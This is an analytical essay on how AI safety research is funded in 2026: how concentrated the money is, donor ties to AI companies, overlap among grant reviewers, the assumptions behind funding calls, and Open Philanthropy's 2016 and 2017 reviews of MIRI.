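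The five funders were not fully separate either. Coefficient Giving lists CSET among the organisations it has supported, so some of CSET's money may have come from Coefficient Giving. None of this counts against FAR.AI's research, and the smaller funders may have examined it carefully. But if Coefficient Giving stopped funding FAR.AI, the other four would have to increase their support many times over to replace the lost money. An organisation that wants to show its independence would do better to publish each funder's share and the length of each grant.

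### Donors with a stake in AI companies

In 2021 Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, and Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research (now Macroscopic) also invested. The round connects four of the thirteen funders in the table to one AI company, though their holdings may have changed since then. The OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI is a more direct tie.

Much more money of this kind may be coming. Anthropic has gone public, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. The company will also put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, according to Reuters' *Factbox-Anthropic's public benefit fund and how it compares* (2026). In *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, Olson (2026) expects the stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI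 to create the world's largest charities.

In an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, discussed an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that put the new philanthropic assets at $370 billion. If donors spent 10% a year, they would give about $37 billion annually, presumably most of it to other causes. Five percent of that annual spending would still match everything in Manifund's 2026 column. Berger said that Coefficient Giving was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", and that nobody knew how much of this money it would handle, because each donor will decide individually.

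Such ties create two problems. A donor whose fortune depends on AI companies might avoid research that embarrasses those companies, perhaps without noticing. And if AI shares fall, many grantees could lose their renewals in the same year. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* argues that money for auditing AI would then shrink just as the case for auditing grew stronger. A commenter quoted by Chen suggested instead that funding might be much less valuable if AI had stalled.

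The commenter's point is reasonable for work aimed at systems that companies expect to build within a year or two. It is much weaker for theory and other slow research, which would have time to produce results if AI progress slowed. A crash could therefore cut funding for agendas that need long timelines just when long timelines looked most likely.

Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures have taken steps against the first problem. Under a policy announced in October 2026, they will by default keep no stake in the AI and biosecurity companies they invest in. They will give the equity to the Against Malaria Foundation, which welcomed the commitment in *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). Coefficient Giving expects these investments to reach hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027, so this removes a real conflict of interest. But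 the policy doesn't make the rest of a donor's fortune independent of AI.

Astralis goes further. It refuses money from major AI companies and their employees, and no single donor dominates its pool. But it accounts for only about 5% of the money expected in 2026, and its rule about where donations come from doesn't show grantees how its donors invest.

### Does money lead research or follow it?

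If funders paid for an agenda before anyone was working on it, their beliefs probably helped to create it. Their beliefs explain less about what the field looks like if they started funding the agenda after researchers had already taken it up.

A dataset published in July 2026 covers 323 events in the field's history, from 2005 to June 2026, and gives yearly counts of papers that match search terms for each agenda. It shows funding rising before research in some areas but not in others. Papers on interpretability rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025, but the dataset contains only about $1 million in grants for that work. Research on testing models for dangerous abilities began to attract dedicated organisations in 2022, but the dataset shows no grants for it until 2024 and almost $97 million from then on, mostly from governments. Spending on AI governance rose before the number of publications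 did. Open Philanthropy gave Redwood Research about $20 million in 2021 and 2022, before Redwood set out its agenda for controlling untrusted models.

The interpretability figure doesn't include all of the field's funding. AI companies paid many of the researchers directly, the dataset counts investment in start-ups separately, and general grants to an organisation may not be listed under any topic. Philanthropists were therefore probably not the main backers of interpretability, though the research may still have been expensive. Yearly totals also can't show what caused what, because a new model can attract researchers and funders at the same time.

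Coefficient Giving's account of its own decisions includes examples of money following research and of money coming years before it. In 2025, after its slow start on technical research, it more than tripled its grants in that area because better AI had made experiments on models more productive. In 2019, it had given $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a training programme that now runs several groups of around 100 people a year and reports that over 80% of its alumni work in AI safety and security.

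Funders seem to take the lead mainly in backing people and new organisations, and to follow others' lead on topics. Their beliefs would then influence which ideas grow more than which ideas appear. A database of grants by topic would also be a poor measure of their influence, since a training grant in one year may shape several agendas five years later.

### Why the largest funder wants more funders

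Coefficient Giving itself argued in October 2025 that the field needs more donors. Good Ventures declines some projects that Coefficient Giving's staff think are outstanding, including some from conservative groups working on AI policy. Many grantees want only a minority of their money from any one source, so funding from another donor can let them accept more from Good Ventures. Other funders can also correct Coefficient Giving's blind spots. The field is short of money overall, too. Philanthropists spent roughly 20 times as much on climate change in 2023 as on AI safety and security in 2024.

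*It looks like there are some good funding opportunities*, a forum post from around the end of 2024, listed work that Good Ventures was not funding, or not fully funding. The list included many think tanks outside the United States, which didn't want to look as if an American organisation was influencing them. It also included most "agent foundations" research (the mathematical study of idealised agents), which Open Philanthropy had judged to be below its funding bar.

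Coefficient Giving says the projects it recommends to outside donors are typically 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. It was also recruiting donors when it made this estimate, which rests on the same staff's judgment as the rest of the portfolio. A donor other than Good Ventures can solve the first two problems while following Coefficient Giving's recommendations. But correcting a blind spot requires a donor who sometimes disagrees with Coefficient Giving about what is good, and its partnerships team was already advising more than 20 individual donors in this area.

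The difference could be very large if the new AI money arrives and doubles the 2026 total. If the extra $1.85 billion came from many small donors who chose for themselves, the effective number of funders would rise from 3 to about 12. If all of them followed Coefficient Giving's recommendations, it would fall to 1.7, lower than in 2025. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post recruiting for Coefficient Giving's AI teams, suggests that the second case is closer to how things work now. It reports that dozens of philanthropists hope to deploy tens of billions of dollars in the next several years, but that most of that money depends on "a tiny number of grant and investment advisors".

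## Tracing the people who judge proposals for several funders

If much of the new money will follow a few advisers, a count of funders has to come with a count of the people advising them. No systematic study of how often the same people judge proposals for several AI safety funders appears to exist. Many funders publish some names, though, so anyone can make a rough count in an afternoon:

1. List the people each funder names as judging proposals, with the date of the list.
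2. Mark anyone who appears on more than one list and, separately, anyone who used to work for another funder.
3. Note whether each person can approve a grant, can recommend one through a process that turns ratings into money, or can only advise.
4. Divide the number of shared names by the number of different names on all the lists.

The overlap between two panels is the number of people who sit on both divided by the number of different people across the two. Two panels of ten with two members in common have 18 different people between them, so their overlap is 2/18, or 11%.

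### Five lists of names

The table uses Manifund's lists from November 2026, except for the recommenders, whom the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) named in 2025.

| Funder | Named people | Also on another list | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightcone Commons | 15 | Lundin, Mowshowitz, Parikh, Soares | Rank projects for funders, who choose whom to follow |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 9, plus 3 anonymous | Mowshowitz, Soares | Rate projects for Tallinn, who chooses how far to defer |
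| Schmidt Sciences | 5 | Zhang | Advise |
| Transformative AI Fund | 3 | Lundin, Parikh | Lundin heads the fund, and the other two advise |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 1 | Zhang | Runs the fund |

The lists have 33 entries but name only 28 people, five of whom (18%) appear twice. Of these five, Lowe Lundin heads the Transformative AI Fund, and Caleb Parikh ran its predecessor, the Long-Term Future Fund. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). JueYan Zhang runs the Tactical Opportunities Fund and sits on Schmidt's advisory board. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, is the most regular reviewer among them. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, he mentions taking part in SFF's process four times.

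The overlap depends heavily on which people and roles are counted. Leaving out everyone who only advises removes Schmidt's whole board and two of the three people named at the Transformative AI Fund, and the overlap falls to 3/23, or 13%. Counting earlier roles raises it to at least 8/28, or 29%, by adding Ajeya Cotra of Schmidt's board, who used to work at Open Philanthropy, and two of Lightcone's evaluators, Oliver Habryka and the blogger Scott Alexander. Habryka, who founded Lightcone Commons, helped manage the Long-Term Future Fund, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists Alexander as a recommender.

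The overlap percentage can also understate the tie between two funders when one has many more evaluators than the other. Two of the three people at the Transformative AI Fund evaluate for Lightcone Commons, but the overlap is only 2/16, or 13%, because Lightcone has so many other evaluators. It helps to report the shared evaluators as a fraction of the shorter list as well, which here is two-thirds.

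The biggest gap is Coefficient Giving, which expects to supply more than half of this year's money but has no comparable list of reviewers. It does name the grantmakers behind some large awards, such as Jake Mendel and Matt MacDermott for the Redwood Research grant. None of the staff it named in September 2026 appears in the table. Its links to other funders are mostly through people who have left.

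### Following people from job to job

According to her staff profiles at Open Philanthropy and METR, Ajeya Cotra joined Open Philanthropy in July 2016, led its technical AI safety programme in 2024 and worked on its AI strategy in 2025. She now assesses risks at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Schmidt Sciences' page on Cotra still gives her old title, so anyone who copied it would record a past link between the two funders as a current one.

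The count includes only roles at funders, so it leaves out another of her ties. According to Redwood Research's *Ajeya Cotra*, she sat on Redwood's board while leading Open Philanthropy's technical grantmaking, and Open Philanthropy had funded Redwood. A seat on a grantee's board could affect a grantmaker's judgment as much as a role at a second funder.

Manifund reports that Michael Belinsky led Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme and left for the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026. But Schmidt Sciences' *James Fox* names Fox as the programme's leader, and its *Mike Belinsky* describes a broader job helping to manage its AI institute and design its programmes. Belinsky isn't among the three people Manifund lists on the OpenAI Foundation's AI resilience team, so he may have little to do with the foundation's alignment grants. Jacob Trefethen also moved to the foundation, from Coefficient Giving,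 but Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) lists him as head of its life sciences programme. Neither move is good evidence yet that the OpenAI Foundation will judge alignment research as Schmidt Sciences and Coefficient Giving do.

People can also move from a funder to a grantee. Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution, was previously chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, which runs the Alignment Project. Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution is two and a half times what SFF expects to distribute in 2026. Whoever runs an organisation of that size decides which projects go ahead, much as a funder would. To the extent that Irving's views shaped the institute's research priorities, his judgment now guides how money from both the Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving is spent, although the two seem to be separate sources.

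### One fund closes and its managers carry on

The Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026. Parikh gave the reasons in *Closing the LTFF*, noting that the other managers might not share all of them. By design, most managers had other jobs in the field, and those jobs had come to seem more valuable than reviewing small grants. Some of the grants Parikh liked best, such as those to individuals or for-profit companies, created legal risks for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which housed the fund. To suit the centre, he had gradually narrowed the range of grants he would consider. Many other funders had also moved into the same work since 2017.

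The fund had about $3.7 million left. The managers set aside about $2.8 million for existing applicants and similar projects, mostly through Lightcone Commons' first round, and kept the final say over that money. The other $0.9 million went to start the Transformative AI Fund under Lundin. Several managers planned to keep making grants part-time through Lightcone Commons and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, a spin-off from the old fund.

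Without the old name, a directory of funders still lists three others, but Parikh has a role at all three. He is managing director of the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, an evaluator for Lightcone Commons and an adviser to the Transformative AI Fund. He and his colleagues retired the old name because they saw its record as "mostly a reflection of particular people's judgement", and the new team had not yet earned that record. By the same reasoning, donors who want a second opinion should check who is giving it before they consider the fund's name.

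The best evidence that shared staff can affect decisions comes from an earlier change at the same fund. In 2023 the chairs of the Long-Term Future Fund and a sister fund, both run by EA Funds, also worked at Open Philanthropy. Their supervisor there sat on the board of the parent charity and regularly advised the head of EA Funds. EA Funds announced that both chairs would step down, partly to bring in more perspectives and make people more willing to disagree with Open Philanthropy.

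The head of EA Funds had talked to several fund managers who thought they should give Open Philanthropy's views more weight in funding decisions. Neither the head nor the Open Philanthropy grantmaker who evaluated EA Funds thought this necessary. Open Philanthropy influenced these managers' thinking even though most of the Long-Term Future Fund's money came from other donors. This is one person's account, and it includes no estimate of how many grants were affected.

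### Votes, advice and hidden names

A reviewer's title doesn't reliably show whether they can approve or block a grant. In 2026 SFF invited nine outside organisations to give opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants. It later said that they had no decision-making power and that its earlier messages had wrongly suggested they could approve or veto grants. A list of who judges proposals should still include them as advisers, because non-binding advice can be persuasive, as it was when Open Philanthropy consulted technical advisers about MIRI in 2016. SFF has named four of the panel members, and one of them, FAR.AI, also receives SFF money.

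At the OpenAI Foundation, the people who formally vote on grants may not be the ones who judge their technical merit. The foundation's job advertisement *Program Officer, AI Model Safety* describes someone who will investigate grants and recommend them to the board. The board now includes Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, according to the OpenAI Foundation. Another director, Zico Kolter, also advises the Alignment Project. Most of the other directors come from business, law or government, and will probably rely on the program officer, Christiano or Kolter to assess technical proposals.

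The effect of sharing a reviewer also depends on whether that reviewer can block a grant. Lightcone Commons gives evaluators and funders no way to stop other funders' grants. An evaluator whom several funders follow can therefore lead them all to fund a bad project, but one who wrongly dislikes a good project can't prevent it from being funded. At Coefficient Giving, a typical grant needs the investigator and one other person to agree, so either of them can stop it. When funders with rules like this share reviewers, the same good project is more likely to be rejected twice.

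Anonymous reviewers make the overlap between funders uncertain, but a reader can calculate the possible range. Of the 22 people named as evaluators by Lightcone Commons or SFF, two (9%) evaluate for both. If none of SFF's three anonymous recommenders also evaluates for Lightcone, the true figure is 8%. If all three do, it is 23%. In SFF's 2024 round, half of the twelve recommenders were anonymous, so a count based on the other six would be of very little use.

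### A similar background and a small pool

Reviewers who have never shared an employer may still have learned grantmaking in the same place. In 2025 the former head of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, looked through the public profiles of AI safety grantmaking staff at Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, the Long-Term Future Fund and SFF, and found nobody who had made grants outside effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Six people had worked for other charities, but one had mainly raised money, three had been team leads or front-line staff, and two had briefly held unrelated jobs.

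The census may have missed people, because LinkedIn pages and staff biographies can leave out old jobs, and its author asked readers to report anyone missing. The author's organisation had also sought money from these funders, and the census formed part of an argument that the funders judge proposals too informally. Even if complete, the census covers grantmaking experience, not beliefs about AI. It also leaves out newer funders with more varied staff. Belinsky had advised foundations at a consultancy before joining Schmidt, and Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, ran the Gates Foundation for six years.

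Funders could reply that they keep choosing from the same group because few people can judge this work. EA Funds wrote in 2023 that it had struggled to hire fund managers, and that it understood Open Philanthropy had too. Candidates had few chances to practise grantmaking and few experienced managers to learn from. Many had other valuable work to do, and some worried that a link with effective altruism would limit their careers. In its advertisement, the OpenAI Foundation asks for at least three years' experience in AI safety and counts existing relationships across the field as an advantage, so anyone who qualifies will probably already know many of the grant applicants.

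The reply is partly right, since a reviewer who can't follow the research is easy to mislead. But the pool is larger than it seems from the recurring names. SFF named twelve recommenders across its 2024 and 2025 rounds, only three of whom were in both. Twelve of Lightcone's fifteen evaluators were not among them. Pay may help attract more reviewers. Lightcone gives evaluators 2% of the money they direct, which would average about $60,000 each on a $45 million round if the full fee applied to every dollar. The fee also gives evaluators a reason to appeal to the funders who choose which of them to follow.

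None of this shows that the newer reviewers are as good as the regulars. If they are clearly worse, a funder might reasonably keep using the regulars and accept some shared error in return for better individual decisions.

### What shared names leave out

Suppose two funders each average the scores of ten reviewers, and two of the reviewers work for both. If the reviewers' errors are otherwise independent, the errors in the two averages have a correlation of 2/10, or 0.2. Replacing the two shared reviewers would reduce the correlation to zero.

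Now suppose that any two reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.3, perhaps because they trained together or read the same arguments. The correlation between the two panels' averages is then 0.85 with two shared reviewers and still 0.81 with none. Low overlap is therefore weak evidence of independence, because two panels with no shared members can make nearly the same mistakes.

High overlap is also weak evidence that reviewers think alike. Habryka says he wants Lightcone Commons to bring together people who strongly disagree. Its evaluators include Soares and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, alongside Yafah Edelman, chief strategy officer at Epoch AI. They may read the same websites and still rank projects very differently.

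Knowing who the reviewers were can also help explain apparent disagreements. SFF's main track contributed far less than its Freedom track to the 2025 recommendation for MIRI, but Soares, MIRI's president, was one of the main track's six recommenders. He presumably didn't evaluate his own organisation, so at least some of that gap may come from a conflict of interest rather than a difference of opinion.

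Lightcone Commons already collects better evidence than any list of names. Each evaluator ranks projects in the order they would fund them, and by default every funder and evaluator on the platform can see the ranking. Comparing those rankings, ideally from before any discussion, would show directly how far the evaluators agree and on which kinds of project. Lightcone could publish the correlations without revealing anyone's opinion of a particular applicant. It had published no results from its first round by 1 November 2026.

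## Reading funding criteria for shared assumptions

Two reviewers who have never met can both reject a theory proposal because they expect powerful AI to arrive before theory can help. A list of reviewers' names wouldn't show that shared belief, but funders often reveal their own beliefs when they invite applications, because they have to explain why they want some kinds of research more than others.

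### Four questions to ask about a call

A reader can start with these questions:

- When does the funder expect powerful AI to arrive?
- Does the funder expect it to come from deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data?
- Do applicants have to work with current models?
- What would the funder count as progress?

How firmly each answer binds applicants also matters. A funder might open a call with a forecast and then ignore it when choosing grants, or make no forecast but accept only experiments on today's models. One way to tell is to invent a project that would help only if the assumption were false, and see whether a researcher could apply with it. If the rules exclude the project, the assumption is a requirement. If the funder would consider it but set a higher bar, the assumption is a preference. If the project would face the same bar as any other, the assumption is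 only background. This classification takes judgment, so two people should code each call separately and compare their answers.

The table covers two calls from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and one from Schmidt Sciences. In 2021 Open Philanthropy asked for alignment projects that worked with deep learning systems. Its 2025 call, *A Call for AI Safety Research*, is the one described earlier, with 21 research areas. Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) is the research agenda behind its latest call.

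| | Open Philanthropy, 2021 | Open Philanthropy, 2025 | Schmidt Sciences, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | $15.7m awarded | About $40m planned | Grants of up to $5m or more |
| Powerful AI arrives | Plausibly later this century | Perhaps in a few years | No date |
| From deep learning? | Yes (requirement) | Yes (strong preference) | Yes (requirement to address frontier AI) |
| Work with current models? | Deep learning systems required | Preferred, with a high bar for most alternatives | Expected, though theory about training can qualify |
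| What counts as progress | Avoiding specific failures of training, or otherwise reducing the risk of AI taking power | Provoking, catching, preventing or predicting misbehaviour | Measurements and fixes that still work in new conditions |

Open Philanthropy's view of when advanced AI would arrive changed much more than its view of what technology would produce it. By 2025 it wanted to prepare for AI that could automate most knowledge work within a few years, but it still mainly sought research on neural networks.

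The forecast in the 2021 call also came from the funder's own research. In a public draft of Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* (2021), the footnote supporting the forecast cites reports by Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson and a series by Holden Karnofsky, all of whom worked at Open Philanthropy. It cites no independent forecast. The two staff members who wrote the background section warned, though, that it might not represent the views of Open Philanthropy as a whole.

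In the 2025 call, all eight starred areas involve work on language models or other trained networks. The three areas marked with a dagger, for which Open Philanthropy set a high bar, are furthest from mainstream experiments: new and more transparent kinds of model, conceptual work on the risks, and entirely new approaches to superintelligence. Only one of the areas without a dagger is plainly theoretical, and it concerns why trained networks generalise as they do. A mathematician whose theory of reasoning had nothing to do with neural networks would have been ineligible in 2021, and in 2025 would have had to apply in a daggered area or outside the list.

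It is one assumption that powerful AI will come from deep learning and another that today's models are good stand-ins for it. The first looks much safer than it did ten years ago. The second is riskier, and most of the starred areas depend on it to some extent. Open Philanthropy acknowledged in the 2025 call that many techniques for making early transformative AI safe would probably break down as AI became more capable.

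It also did not treat short timelines as a reason to give up on theory, which a reader who coded only the dates would miss. In a footnote, it acknowledged that basic research often takes decades to become useful, but gave three ways such research might still help: dangerous capabilities might take many years to arrive, society might slow AI down, or AI assistants might finish the research quickly.

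Schmidt Sciences shares the focus on frontier AI but wants somewhat different work. It excludes searches for jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its safety training) unless they contribute to the basic science of robustness, while Open Philanthropy starred new techniques for finding them. Schmidt also has a subsection on risks from interacting AI systems, which Open Philanthropy didn't list as a separate area. Schmidt excludes projects that are only about interpretability, but it runs a separate programme for those.

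### Checking the call against the grants

A funding call may restrict which projects qualify without restricting who can run them. Open Philanthropy named 23 recipients from its 2021 call, and all but one worked at universities or similar academic institutes. Fifteen were working on better human feedback or on making models truthful, which both fit the funder's account of how training could go wrong. Applicants had to explain how their results would reduce the risk, and Open Philanthropy promised to examine that explanation critically. But a machine learning professor could write a good explanation without believing the forecast behind it.

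A single call for proposals can also cover only a small part of a funder's work. If Open Philanthropy spent exactly the $40 million it planned for its 2025 call, that was about a ninth of what it committed to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding that year.

The staff who draft a call may have consulted more widely than its final text suggests. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* describes placements at the funder and mentions participants drafting sections of future calls under a mentor's guidance, usually after long literature reviews and conversations with many outsiders. One mentor, the program officer Jake Mendel, lists interpretability among his fields. Outsiders' views can widen the list of topics, but the mentor still guides what goes into it.

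### The review of MIRI in 2016

An assumption affected one of Open Philanthropy's decisions in 2016, about how much to give the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In its main research programme, Agent Foundations, MIRI was looking for a mathematical account of how an ideal reasoner would form beliefs and make decisions. Few people were clearly qualified to judge this work, so Open Philanthropy set up an extensive review.

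MIRI submitted five recent results. One, by Fallenstein and Kumar, was about how a computer system can reason reliably about systems like itself. The other four were about assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to prove. They were a draft by Vadim Kosoy on "optimal predictors", two papers by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, and an unpublished result called logical induction. At Open Philanthropy's request, MIRI favoured work by newer staff, partly to avoid papers that Paul Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's advisers, might have worked on with MIRI.

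The other three advisers were Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of the four reviewed each written paper. Open Philanthropy also commissioned outside reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. None of them saw logical induction, because MIRI hadn't written it up and wanted to keep it confidential. Christiano and Daniel Dewey, a program officer, heard a presentation of it and wrote the reviews. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda and how it might make AI safer. The advisers and the three staff members responsible for the decision then met for a day.

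Most reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, though Fallenstein and Kumar's paper was an exception and Kosoy's got very mixed reviews. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years.

The advisers generally doubted that solving MIRI's research problems would be crucial for reducing the risks. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy called its low view of the agenda's potential "particularly tentative", and some advisers thought versions of the research could be very valuable.

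Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers, but gave $500,000 for one year. One reason it gave anything was that its own assessment might be wrong. Another was that MIRI added intellectual diversity. MIRI was unusually pessimistic about making AI safe, and Open Philanthropy thought the field would benefit from people who concentrated on how standard approaches could fail. It also wanted to recognise MIRI's early work on the alignment problem and the time its staff had put into the review.

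Open Philanthropy funded a hedge against its own judgment being wrong, though it gave a third of the annual amount it had considered. This is evidence against the idea that funders back only agendas that fit their forecasts.

### Judging quality and forecasting relevance

Open Philanthropy used eight outside reviewers to help judge MIRI's progress, but relied on four advisers and its own staff to judge relevance.

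Those four had all co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper about safety problems in machine learning, and had already chosen a different approach from MIRI's for their own research. They could still have been right, but their agreement about relevance was weaker evidence than agreement among four people who had little in common. They also didn't agree about everything. Christiano, who had thought about these questions the longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI.

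In 2017, Dewey estimated that if little other alignment research took place, a mature version of MIRI's theory would have about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI. He lowered this to about 10% because he expected another approach, training AI to reason from human examples and feedback, to leave the theory with little to add. His confidence in that approach rested heavily on the writing of Christiano, who was also a reviewer of MIRI and so influenced both sides of the comparison.

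Dewey added that much of the chance he gave MIRI's theory of applying to advanced AI came from the possibility that such AI wouldn't look much like the systems of the time. As a made-up example, suppose the theory has a 2% chance of helping if deep learning produces transformative AI within 20 years, and an 18% chance otherwise. A reviewer who thinks the two cases equally likely gets 10%. One who is 90% sure of the deep learning case gets 3.6%, and one who gives it 20% gets 14.8%. The highest estimate is about four times the lowest, even though all three reviewers agree about the quality of the mathematics.

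A single overall score doesn't show how much the reviewer's forecast affected it. If that forecast is wrong, the same error recurs across applications, and better proofs from the applicants won't correct it.

Judgments of quality can go wrong too. Dewey took the lack of enthusiasm among AI researchers as evidence against MIRI's theory, but he noted that few professional philosophers had taken up MIRI's work on decision theory either, even though he thought it was a very significant advance. He attributed the philosophers' lack of interest to social factors and poor communication. He found that explanation less convincing for the AI researchers, partly because the reviewers had described the papers accurately and praised some of them.

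### MIRI's reply and the larger grant

MIRI answered in a fundraising post that autumn. It was pessimistic about making advanced AI safe without techniques more principled than existing machine learning. It hoped to inspire AI researchers to build systems people could understand well enough to align. It thought smarter-than-human AI might be 15 or 150 years away.

This plan needed time, because if deep learning produced powerful AI quickly, companies would have chosen their designs before MIRI's ideas could influence them. The advisers' forecast was therefore a problem for MIRI even if MIRI was right about how its research would help.

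MIRI also objected to the review. A staff member pointed out in a comment on the post that, of the papers MIRI had sent, Open Philanthropy had excluded the only one written for academic publication. A leading AI conference had accepted that paper. MIRI had predicted that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion, whether or not MIRI had made real progress. If that was right, the reviews were weak evidence of the work's quality, but donors also had almost no way to check the work except by relying on people who had already spent a long time talking to MIRI.

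Another commenter found Open Philanthropy's doubts convincing and bet $1,000 at even odds that its next review would be no more favourable. He lost the bet in 2017, when Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. That was $1.25 million a year, two and a half times the first grant and close to the amount Open Philanthropy had rejected in 2016.

The main change was a very positive review of logical induction, the result that no outside reviewer had seen the year before. The reviewer was a machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and whom the field regarded as outstanding. On balance, its advisers' views still left Open Philanthropy sceptical of the research's value, but the review made it more confident that MIRI's work had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable, given how different it was from other safety research. Open Philanthropy had also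 made more grants in the area by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like a strong endorsement.

The 2017 decision therefore mostly reflected a higher opinion of the research's quality, with little sign that the forecast had changed. It also shows how much one reviewer can matter in a small field. Open Philanthropy said it wouldn't usually make such a grant on the basis of one review, but this one helped add $750,000 a year.

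By late 2024, Open Philanthropy had judged most agent foundations research to be below its funding bar. MIRI turned mainly to policy and public communication that year, and its agent foundations researchers left to continue their work elsewhere. Later grants to MIRI, such as those from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, are therefore a poor measure of support for its original agenda.

The advisers' 20-year period ends in 2036, and Coefficient Giving now considers the case they worried about likely enough to have a team planning for it. But that case would confirm only half of their judgment, because they also believed that MIRI's mathematics would be of little use for deep learning systems, and nobody has properly tested that belief. If companies fail to align these systems because they don't understand how the systems reason, MIRI will have been right that theory was needed, though its own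 theory might still have been wrong.

### Fewer approvals and faster grants

The same funder has since backed other mathematical research on AI safety, including through a grant to Resolution and $10 million, approved in 12 days, for Jacob Tsimerman's Mathematical AI Safety Institute. According to Hemmadi (2026), the institute will develop methods for quantifying AI's risks, with Tsimerman as its scientific director. Tsimerman, a mathematician, won the Fields Medal in July and then took leave from the University of Toronto to work on AI safety at OpenAI.

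The grant is 20 times the size of MIRI's first one, for which Open Philanthropy consulted a dozen reviewers. The comparison is a little unfair, because a Fields Medal largely establishes mathematical ability, and Coefficient Giving was backing a person and a new organisation, with no finished papers to assess. But a medal can't show whether top mathematicians will produce something useful in time, or whether a director's work at an AI company creates a conflict of interest. Twelve days is little time to consult outsiders about either question.

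Open Philanthropy's senior leadership used to discuss each write-up with the investigator and decide together, often within one or two weeks. The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, has since cut the usual sign-off to one person besides the investigator, which could save a couple of weeks at most. It has also shortened the investigations themselves, which probably saves more time but gives investigators fewer chances to discover that they are wrong.

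How much protection an extra approval gives depends on its independence. Suppose 30 of 100 proposals are good, and each person who checks them approves 80% of the good ones and 20% of the weak ones:

| Who has to approve | Good grants | Weak grants | Share that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator only | 24 | 14 | 63% |
| Investigator and one independent colleague | 19 | 3 | 87% |
| Investigator and two independent colleagues | 15 | 1 | 96% |
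| Investigator and a colleague who always agrees | 24 | 14 | 63% |

With these numbers, requiring approval from one independent colleague removes 11 weak grants and 5 good ones. Requiring a second colleague's approval removes only 2 more weak grants and another 4 good ones. One approval besides the investigator's could therefore be about right, provided the colleague really might say no. If everyone at the funder shares the same forecast, a third or fourth signature would do little to catch a mistake in it.

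Extra approvals can still catch other problems, such as a careless budget or a friendship between an investigator and an applicant. Coefficient Giving requires investigators to keep a list of relationships and financial interests that might cause conflicts. When fewer people check each grant, more depends on investigators disclosing these ties fully.

The case for speed rests partly on the same forecast as the choice of topics. A three-month delay uses up 8% of the remaining time if transformative AI is three years away, but about 1% if it is 20 years away, which makes a careful review much easier to justify. Coefficient Giving also has a reason that depends less on timelines. It expects much more philanthropic money to enter the field and wants organisations to grow early enough to use it well.

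A funder could get outside reviews without losing much speed by approving a small first grant quickly and commissioning the reviews before a larger one. Open Philanthropy roughly followed this pattern with its two grants to MIRI, except that it did most of the reviewing before the small grant.

### The dispute over scoring rubrics

In 2025 the former head of the Center for AI Policy complained that none of the major AI safety funders scored applications against written criteria. He was writing about grants for AI governance and advocacy, so his evidence doesn't show how the same funders judge technical research. Several of them had turned down his organisation for funding.

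He had spent five years helping to run grant competitions for homelessness services. Applicants there could earn up to 8 points for providing as many apartments as they had promised. Independent judges scored what couldn't be counted, and the organisers published the results. By contrast, when Open Philanthropy rejected his application, it praised his group's policy ideas and doubted the group's "political aptitudes", but gave no scores or benchmarks. He argued that rubrics help applicants plan and make it harder for reviewers to favour whatever feels familiar, and that funders could still overrule the total if they wrote down why.

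The funders did have criteria. Open Philanthropy's governance call listed six, including an applicant's track record, strategic judgment and explanation of how the work would help. Its investigators also moved from a list of questions to a more formal template for their write-ups. Schmidt Sciences (2026) lists six criteria for technical work, with separate ones for scientific quality and potential impact, and staff and outside reviewers weigh them "holistically". The Long-Term Future Fund scored each application from −5 to +5, but reviewers didn't have to break the score down. The complaint is therefore strongest as a criticism of missing weights and explanations.

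Research funders have good reason to use informal judgment. Apartments are easy to count, but counting papers would reward researchers for writing many easy ones. The former head replied that funders could add measures of quality, as he had done when he checked that shelters' beds were clean as well as occupied. But quality is harder to measure in a new theory, whose value may remain unclear for years.

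Open Philanthropy's first grant to MIRI is a better argument for discretion. MIRI would probably have received nothing under a rubric that scored only quality and relevance. The staff could weigh how unusual the research was and how uncertain they were about their own judgment. A rubric could include both, but only if its designers had thought of them beforehand.

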